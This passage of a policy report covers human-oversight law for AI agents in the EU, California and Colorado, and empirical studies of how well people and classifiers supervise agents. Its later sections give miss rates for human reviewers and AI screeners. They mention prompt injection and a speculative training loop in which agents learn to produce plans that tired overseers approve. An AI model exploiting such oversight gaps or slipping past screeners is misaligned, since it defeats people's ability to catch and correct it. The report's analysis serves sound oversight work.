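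The new Congress is also unlikely to pass strict limits of its own quickly. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a select panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

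### When a California law could apply

Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days. He expected it to take five or six months longer if it were left to the next administration, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). The legislature has little time to act before he leaves office. Legislative expert Chris Micheli explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new legislature will meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. Bills from the previous session don't carry over.

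The date on which a law applies then depends on how legislators pass it:

| Route | What it takes | When the law applies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | A simple majority | 1 January 2028 | Could come after the period that supporters fear most |
| Urgency measure | Two-thirds of both houses | The day the governor signs | A few opponents can weaken the bill |
| Special session | A simple majority, after the governor calls the session | About three months after the session ends | Depends on Becerra's willingness to call it |

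Under California's constitution, a law passed in a special session normally takes effect on the 91st day after the session closes, unless it is also an urgency measure. Wiblin's figure of three months is therefore a better guide than Newsom's suggestion that such a law would apply immediately. If Becerra called a session in January and it closed on 26 February, the law would apply from 28 May 2027, just before the summer in which Wiblin thinks full RSI might become possible.

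Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass an urgency measure without Republican votes. They could lose only a few of their own members' votes, though, and the companies would know whom to lobby. The cap would be an obvious concession, especially since Becerra's statement didn't mention it. Legislators could split the package, passing shutdown plans and incident reports as an urgency measure and the cap by simple majority in a special session. The cap would take effect later, but its opponents couldn't delay the rest.

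If the law starts early, the state will also need people ready to carry it out. According to Wolffe, Newsom planned to issue an executive order in the week of 7 December so that agencies could begin their administrative work before any bill passed. In September he had already ordered them to speed up work on the laws on verification organisations and auditor registration. Under an executive order, agencies can prepare application forms, hire staff and draft guidance, but they can't license evaluators who don't yet exist. If the duties began in May 2027, the state might have to accept evaluators with provisional licences, or enforce the reporting and shutdown rules first and wait for the deeper reviews.

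## Human oversight duties for deployed agents

A shutdown order deals with a dangerous model, but most harm from a deployed agent is smaller and more local. If an insurer's agent rejects a valid claim, somebody at the insurer has to notice the mistake, understand it and reverse it. The EU, California and Colorado have enacted laws that require this kind of human control in some situations. Colorado's law applies from 1 January 2027, California's from 1 July 2027 and the EU's main rules from 2 December 2027.

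These laws cover particular uses, such as dismissing staff or granting loans, rather than agents specifically, so an agent comes under a law when an organisation uses it for a purpose the law covers. An organisation can therefore have strict duties for an agent in its personnel department and none for the same agent in its mail room.

### What the EU requires of builders and users

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

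Article 14 covers design. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must build a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
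- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last two abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. A manager can ignore a bad recommendation but can't take back an email that an agent has already sent. The provider would probably need to add a delay or an approval step before irreversible actions. Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If someone stops it after it has moved 200 of 500 customer accounts to a new database, the company may have two incomplete sets of records. A safe stop would finish or undo the transfer in progress and record where the work ended.

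Article 14 requires oversight that matches the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A person doesn't generally have to approve each act. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

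Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Providers of other systems must decide, for example, whether to record every web page an agent opened or only its final decision. Recording only final decisions would make it very hard to find out why an agent went wrong, so it probably wouldn't meet the article's purpose.

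Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of overseers, a qualification or an amount of time per decision. But a clerk who needs a director's signature to stop an agent lacks the necessary authority, however well the clerk understands the system.

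Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them.

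Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A company that buys an agent that runs on the provider's servers should get a contractual right to the logs. Otherwise, its overseers may be unable to reconstruct what the agent did.

### When the EU duties start

The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, which would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as safety components that already need outside testing. Most office agents that become high-risk will do so under Annex III.

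The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, describe an exemption for systems on the market or in use before 2 August 2026, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption probably won't cover most agents for long, because companies often replace the underlying model, which looks like a significant design change.

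### When a general-purpose agent becomes high-risk

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. An agent that books travel or tidies spreadsheets isn't on the list. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, contracts and advertising.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an agent is high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales video shows the agent ranking job applicants. The guidelines won't bind courts, even after the Commission adopts them.

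If the provider clearly excludes those uses, the agent stays outside the high-risk rules until someone puts it to a listed use. The organisation that does so can then become the provider, with the design duties as well as the deployer's. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), from the law blog Data Protection Report, gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs or manage performance. A personnel department could therefore take on a software company's duties by writing instructions for an agent it already rents.

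A listed use stays on the list even if a human is involved. The European Commission explains in the draft that human involvement can't change what a system is for. A provider can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory work, and the human's role may help show that the task is minor. The exemption isn't available if the system profiles people.

Under the draft, the Commission would also assess a group of agents as a single system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. For example, one agent might collect a person's records, another score them and a third draft a decision. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise divide a high-risk task into steps that each look harmless.

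### California's rule on dismissal and discipline

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Its definition of these systems covers those that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, which includes many agents.

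If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

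The weak point of human review is the choice of evidence, because a reviewer may check a score against the same data that produced it. For example, an agent might recommend dismissing a warehouse worker for moving too few boxes when a broken scanner undercounted them. A reviewer who looks only at the scanner data will confirm the mistake, while one who talks to the shift supervisor may discover it. The law doesn't require reviewers to consult a source that the agent didn't use, but an employer that wants reliable decisions should require at least one.

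When the employer tells the employee of a decision that relied primarily on the system, it must also give them a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose the system's role, confirm that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and name a human contact. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

The penalty is only $500 per violation, but the law has more force because it shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no record of the human review will find it difficult to prove either. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages,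 but the legislature removed that clause.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill in other ways to get it passed. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on even innocuous tools. The 2026 bill began with a ban on systems that try to predict employees' behaviour, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026). The final text bans predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney's office still called it the first such law in the nation.

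California's existing civil rights and privacy regulations also cover automated employment decisions, but each applies at a different level of reliance on the system. *California's 2026 AI Legislation Wave* (2026), by the employment law firm Littler, suggests that employers might avoid duties such as risk assessments and notices before use by giving people a larger role than SB 947 requires. More human judgement can therefore take a decision outside some of California's rules, but not outside the EU's, because the EU classifies systems by their purpose.

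### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado's law covers more kinds of decision but usually involves a human later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. Hospitals and insurers may have separate rules, because the Act exempts parts of both industries.

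Before using the system for such a decision, the deployer must give notice, which can be a prominent public posting. If the outcome is adverse, it must explain the decision and the system's role within 30 days. The person can then request correction of wrong data and "meaningful human review". The Act defines this unusually closely. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision;
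- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

A person who reads only the agent's summary of a loan application wouldn't meet this test if the bank statements were available. The ban on defaulting to the output is also stricter than Article 14 of the EU Act, which requires only that overseers can remain aware of the temptation to do so. But the ban is harder to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the system 98 times out of 100 may be deferring to it or may be reviewing a system that is usually right.

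The deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose a lender's agent refuses 20,000 applications a year and a tenth of the applicants ask for a review that takes 30 minutes. The lender would need 1,000 hours of staff time, about half of one full-time job. A large bank could hardly call that unreasonable, but a small lender might. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, and a clear standard for this phrase would affect the right's usefulness more than anything else in those rules.

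Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring and human review, and both must keep records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. Repeat offenders and companies that knowingly broke the law can lose that chance.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
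|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Decisions covered | Listed high-risk uses | Discipline and dismissal | Consequential decisions in seven areas |
| When a person must act | Throughout use, in proportion to risk | Before the decision, if the employer relies primarily on the system | After an adverse decision, on request |
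| Records | Logs for at least six months | No fixed period, but the employer must prove compliance | At least three years |

### The Stop Rogue AI Act and other guidance on agents

The three laws depend on an organisation knowing which systems it uses. Often it doesn't, because an employee can start an agent without telling anyone, or a supplier can add one to software already in use. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, starts with this problem. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 9 September 2026.

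The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards and guidance. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, the guidance would help organisations find and track every agent on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor agents as they work, and revoke an agent's access at any time. Monitoring would include detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent. NIST would have a year to produce the standards, which should also cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

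Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, but other private companies could ignore the guidance. The requirement could still influence the wider market, because a software company that adds an inventory and an access switch for federal customers may find it easier to sell everyone the same product. Like the other federal bills, the Stop Rogue AI Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

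Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in its details. Infoblox, which sells network security based on the internet's domain name system, praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system. The company's preference may be technically sound, but NIST would need to hear from organisations without a commercial interest in the standards.

The *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a June draft summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents that act for consumers. The agents would have to act in the user's best interest and show websites that they have valid authorisation. The Commission could quickly restrict products that violated consumers' trust. The proposal would help a shop decide whether to accept an order from an agent, which neither California's nor Colorado's law addresses.

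Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to define the important points at which a person must approve its work. It also covers technical controls and training for users. Its advice on permissions is more directly useful to a company setting up an agent than anything in Article 14, but following the framework is voluntary.

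### Turning the duties into working parts

A company can meet most of these duties with six arrangements. The table matches each one with the closest legal requirement or proposal.

| Arrangement | Closest source |
|---|---|
| A named owner for each agent | Article 26, which requires deployers to assign overseers |
| Limits on permissions | Singapore's framework; the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| Approval before consequential acts | SB 947, for discipline and dismissal |
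| A tested stop | Article 14, which requires a safe halt; Article 26, which requires suspension if a risk appears |
| Logs | Articles 12 and 26; Colorado's three-year rule on records |
| Periodic review | Article 26, which requires monitoring |

The owner needs to know what the agent is for and have the power to switch it off. One person is rarely enough, because agents also run at night and when their owners are on holiday. A deputy needs the same access and training.

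Permissions work best when software enforces them. A browser that couldn't submit forms would have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police, even with the gap in the model's instructions. An agent that answers questions about invoices may need to read the accounts, but it doesn't need permission to make payments.

The company has to decide which acts are consequential enough to need approval. Good candidates are acts that are hard to undo, cost a lot, or affect a person's job, health or legal rights. A simple financial threshold can fail because an agent allowed to pay refunds of up to $50 without approval could pay a $400 refund in eight parts. A daily limit on total refunds to each customer would prevent this.

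A stop button may halt the conversation while jobs the agent has already started continue elsewhere. To test the button, the owner could give the agent a harmless task with several parts, press stop halfway through and check that every part ended. The owner should also confirm that the company can revoke the agent's passwords and payment access without calling the provider.

Logs should record the task, the version of the agent, the data it used, each action, and the name of anyone who approved or changed the result. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the logs. Reviewers can periodically compare them with the agent's original purpose. For example, a company may approve an agent to draft letters, but the agent may be sending them six months later because someone found the approval step annoying and removed it.

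### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

A person can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and intervene, or check its work afterwards. These methods stop different kinds of harm and require very different amounts of labour.

Approval in advance is the only form of oversight that can stop the first harmful act, but it is also the slowest. If an agent proposes 2,000 acts a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approval takes almost 17 hours, which is more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. A company can reserve approval for the few acts that matter most. SB 947 does this for dismissals, because someone wrongly dismissed can lose their home before an appeal succeeds.

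Having a person watch an agent as it works is suitable when the work is slow enough to interrupt or the first few mistakes do little damage. If an agent sends 50 messages a minute and its supervisor needs two minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will send 100 bad messages in that time. A limit of five messages a minute would reduce that to ten. Companies can therefore improve this kind of supervision by slowing the agent down as well as by hiring more supervisors.

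Checking an agent's actions afterwards takes the least effort, because the reviewer can check a sample and choose when to do it. It suits actions that the company can correct, such as mislabeling a document. Colorado's review also happens afterwards, but the affected person has to start it, so it depends on that person knowing about the decision and having the energy to object. Random sampling can find mistakes that nobody complained about.

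### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot program in Utah uses both approval and later checks, and relaxes them as evidence accumulates. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the terms. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

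The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This limit makes the later stages easier to justify, since a wrong cream is usually less dangerous than a wrong pill. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a renewal starts from a doctor's earlier decision.

Physicians can find common faults by reviewing the first 100 cases, but they can't rule out rare ones. If the AI makes a serious error for one patient in 100, the chance of at least one such error among the first 100 patients is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Among 500 patients, it is over 99%. If physicians found no serious errors in 500 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. These figures assume that physicians recognise every error.

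In the last stage, protection depends on the size of the sample. If the AI treated 250 patients a week and a physician checked 25, nine out of ten faulty prescriptions would go unchecked. The sample could still show that errors were becoming more common, so the company and the state should agree in advance on how many errors would bring back full approval. They should also restart the count when the company replaces the model, because 500 good decisions by one model are weak evidence about the next.

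### An agent that screens staff performance

Suppose a retailer has call centres in Lyon, Sacramento and Denver. In early 2028 it rents a general-purpose agent whose vendor has clearly and consistently excluded employment uses. The personnel department connects the agent to call recordings and tells it to score every employee each week and recommend warnings or dismissals.

**Building the agent.** Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a manager's signature on each decision wouldn't change this classification if the agent's output heavily influenced how the company evaluates workers. The exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply either, because scoring individuals' performance is profiling. The retailer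 becomes the agent's provider by giving it this purpose, so the retailer must build in the logs and the means of oversight, and complete a conformity assessment before use.

In Colorado, the retailer is only a deployer, because the Act doesn't treat a company that builds a system for its own internal use as a developer. SB 947 has no design duties, but another new California law, AB 1883, bans AI workplace surveillance that infers employees' emotions. Littler warns that a tool that judges whether a call-centre worker was rude may be hard to distinguish from one the law prohibits. The retailer would be safer if the agent in Sacramento measured whether the employee solved the customer's problem.

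Before the first score in Lyon, the retailer must inform the workers' representatives and the affected employees, and assign trained overseers with authority to stop the agent. In Denver, it must post a notice before the first score if it will use the scores in consequential decisions. SB 947 requires no notice at this point, though California's privacy rules may.

**Weekly scoring.** The Lyon overseers must monitor the agent and make sure the recordings are relevant and representative, as far as the retailer controls them. If the agent gives low scores to employees with strong accents, the retailer may have to suspend it and inform the authorities. California's and Colorado's human review duties don't yet apply to a score that a manager uses only to offer coaching.

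The agent now recommends dismissing one employee in Sacramento and one in Lyon because their calls last too long. In Sacramento, a reviewer listens to the recordings and finds that supervisors had been sending the employee the most difficult complaints. The output is misleading, so the retailer can't use it to dismiss or discipline the employee. In Lyon, an overseer must be able to reject the recommendation, but Articles 14 and 26 don't specifically require anyone to corroborate it first. French employment law may require more.

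**After the decision.** The Denver manager accepts the recommendation and dismisses the employee. Within 30 days, the retailer must explain the agent's role and how to ask for a review. The employee asks for one, and a trained reviewer who can reverse the dismissal must consider the recordings as well as the score. The retailer would struggle to argue that reviewing a single dismissal was commercially unreasonable. If the Lyon manager had done the same, the retailer would have had to tell the employee that it used a high-risk system to help make the decision.

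Since January 2026, a defendant in California can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, according to Littler. The retailer can still dispute whether its own conduct caused the harm. Its best evidence will be the logs and the reviewers' notes. It should keep both in all three cities for at least three years, Colorado's retention period, unless privacy law requires it to delete them sooner.

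The retailer might later let the agent cut low scorers' hours without human approval. Colorado exempts routine scheduling, but not a decision that materially reduces someone's pay, so a cut from 38 hours a week to 20 would probably give the Denver employee a right to review. In Lyon, the existing oversight duties would continue, and the agent's greater autonomy would call for stronger measures. In Sacramento, the retailer would break the law each time the agent acted alone if cutting hours counts as discipline, a term SB 947 doesn't define.

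## How well people supervise AI agents

Oversight laws rely on a trained person with a stop button to notice when an agent makes a mistake. In three controlled studies from 2026, people checking an AI's work caught between 14% and 44% of the errors researchers had planted. They did better when they knew the subject well or when something had just visibly failed.

### Ironies of automation and automation bias

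In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the main one is that operators lose skills and awareness as a system does more by itself, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues later named automation bias and divided it into two errors, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a clerk pays a false invoice because the agent gave no warning. In a commission error, a person abandons a correct judgement because the machine gave a wrong one, as when a clerk doubts a false invoice but pays it on the agent's advice.

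Bodkin and colleagues report that in a 1996 experiment by Mosier's team, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This supports laws that require a named overseer, provided the person knows about the role and expects someone to ask about the results.

### How often people approve what agents ask

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

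As with Colorado's human reviews, a high approval rate may just mean the system is usually right. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they supervise agents. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. By contrast, 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they paid close attention to permission requests.

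Anthropic tested how attentively 1,053 paid testers reviewed an AI agent's permission requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% for commands shown early in a session and about 5% for those shown after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that screened the same commands blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

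The company sells this product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes mattered less than on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The gap is so wide that a more realistic test would probably narrow it but not reverse it.

Anthropic's field data support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic screening. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

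### Errors that look fine

People supervising an agent can see a dangerous command on the screen, but many errors are harder to notice because the agent has finished the job and the result seems to work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's signature, or even a sincere statement that the work is correct, is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked it well.

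Beginners in Python programming fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner group had only six members and the advanced group seven, but the pattern suggests that training overseers only to operate the agent may teach them the wrong skill.

A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

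Experts in other fields miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, while wrongly rejecting 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they often left their own rating unchanged. Overseers have to act on their doubts, which OpenAI also failed to do before the Hugging Face attack.

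Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display of the steps an agent took on the web and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process was reasonable. A study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but companies shouldn't assume that readable logs lead to correct judgements.

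In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. An approval screen with one button for "yes" and a long form for "no" will therefore produce more approvals, whatever the quality of the agent's work.

### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

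Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user must judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces more material than anyone can read, so approval becomes a habit. The user also stops doing the underlying work and loses the skill needed to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as signs of success when training the next agent, that agent may learn to write confident, simple plans that tired people accept.

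This position paper has no experiment of its own and presents the training loop as a possibility. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, often as part of a long plan already under way. Their reply shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may explain part of that gain. In ordinary work, though, people rarely receive a list of the errors they missed.

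The best causal evidence on skill comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who had never used a certain Python library and gave a random half an AI chat assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to work on two tasks with the library, then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, the skill an overseer needs most.

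The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. It did in an earlier pilot with 20 people, but the control group in that pilot struggled with syntax unrelated to the library. The AI group did worse on the quiz in the pilot too.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people who let it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took about two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own approach, so the second group may have learned more because its members were more curious.

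Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require less thought from the user, but they didn't test one. They also measured how well people learned something new over about an hour, not whether experts lost an old skill over years. Their results are stronger evidence of a risk to junior staff, who may never learn to do the work they supervise, than to today's senior overseers.

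### When people do intervene

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), results improved when people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. Supervisors often just ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. This is crude and leaves work unfinished, but supervisors don't have to work out exactly what went wrong.

Experienced users of Claude Code also seem to supervise it differently from beginners, approving fewer individual steps but interrupting more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. Interrupting only when something looks odd could be a sensible use of attention, but the data don't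 show how many problems these users missed.

Even attentive supervisors can miss what an agent does when it acts quickly. Participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) watched closely, but many missed quick actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and couldn't accurately recall afterwards what the agent had done.

### Three thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 3,000 consequential actions a day, such as paying refunds, changing customer records and sending contracts. Reviewing every action for two minutes would take 100 hours, more than twelve people can do in an eight-hour day. Reviewing a random 5% would take five hours but leave the other 95% unchecked.

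Two minutes may be too short for a proper check. Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairs, and a programming task is bigger than a refund. But if each check took ten minutes, a full review would need about 63 people.

Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 actions are harmful and that reviewers recognise 40% of the harmful ones they look at, roughly the rate in Dissanayake's study. The company could also use an AI screener. In Anthropic's March tests, Anthropic's screener wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, the company's screener would block about 25 harmful actions and 12 harmless ones a day.

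| Arrangement | Staff time per day | Harmful actions caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 100 hours | 12 |
| People review a random 5% | 5 hours | 0.6 on average |
| AI screener, with people checking what it blocks | 1.2 hours | 25, if the blocks stand |
| AI screener, plus a random 5% of the rest | 6.2 hours | 25, plus one more about every ten days |

Even with twelve people reading every action, 18 harmful ones would go through. The random sample would catch far fewer harmful actions, but it can reveal a recurring fault. If the same fault produces 30 harmful actions every day, reviewers have about a 45% chance of catching at least one on the first day and a 95% chance within five days. They could then correct the fault. The sample offers almost no protection against a single disastrous payment.

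The screener's figures are the least certain in the table. Anthropic measured the 17% rate on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Those cases also came from programming work, so a company whose agents send contracts would have to measure its own screener.

### What each remedy has been shown to do

The company could rank actions by risk and send only the riskiest to a person. If 60 of the 3,000 qualified, one reviewer could spend eight minutes on each. None of these studies directly compared ranked with unranked review. The closest evidence is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject many plans as a matter of taste, but they are evidently reading the plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that users should oversee changes to the terms of what they have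 delegated instead of approving single actions. The ranking could put a harmful action in the low-risk group, so the company should still review a random sample of that group.

AI screening has the strongest results, and outside testing can improve it further. After Apollo Research reported weaknesses in Anthropic's classifier and the company fixed them, the share of planted attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. People inside a company are better placed to judge whether a user agreed, because they can ask that colleague.

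Screening doesn't remove automation bias, however. If the person checking blocked actions recognises only 40% of the harmful ones and releases every action that looks fine, 15 of the 25 harmful actions will still go ahead. People would probably recognise more than 40%, because a block is a visible warning. It is still safer to keep each block in place until someone records a reason to lift it.

There is less evidence for slowing the agent down before irreversible actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and confirmation for such actions, but as design advice rather than a test result. The studies of people who missed fast actions suggest that a delay would help if somebody uses the time to look. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can be costly and can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth using. An hour's delay matters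 little for a supplier's payment but would make the agent pointless if it applied to every database query.

Trained overseers with protected time should do better than busy users, judging by how skilled programmers caught more and how performance fell over long sessions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and keeping the overseer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval. These ideas come from earlier research on automation, and they didn't test them on agents. Breaks alone can't be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

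### What a statute can reasonably demand

The National Law Review suggests that regulators identify conduct that must not occur, such as an agent entering other systems without authorisation, and let each company decide how to prevent it. But serious failures are rare, so under such a law a company could go years without one even if its overseers noticed nothing, and the regulator would discover the poor oversight only after the harm.

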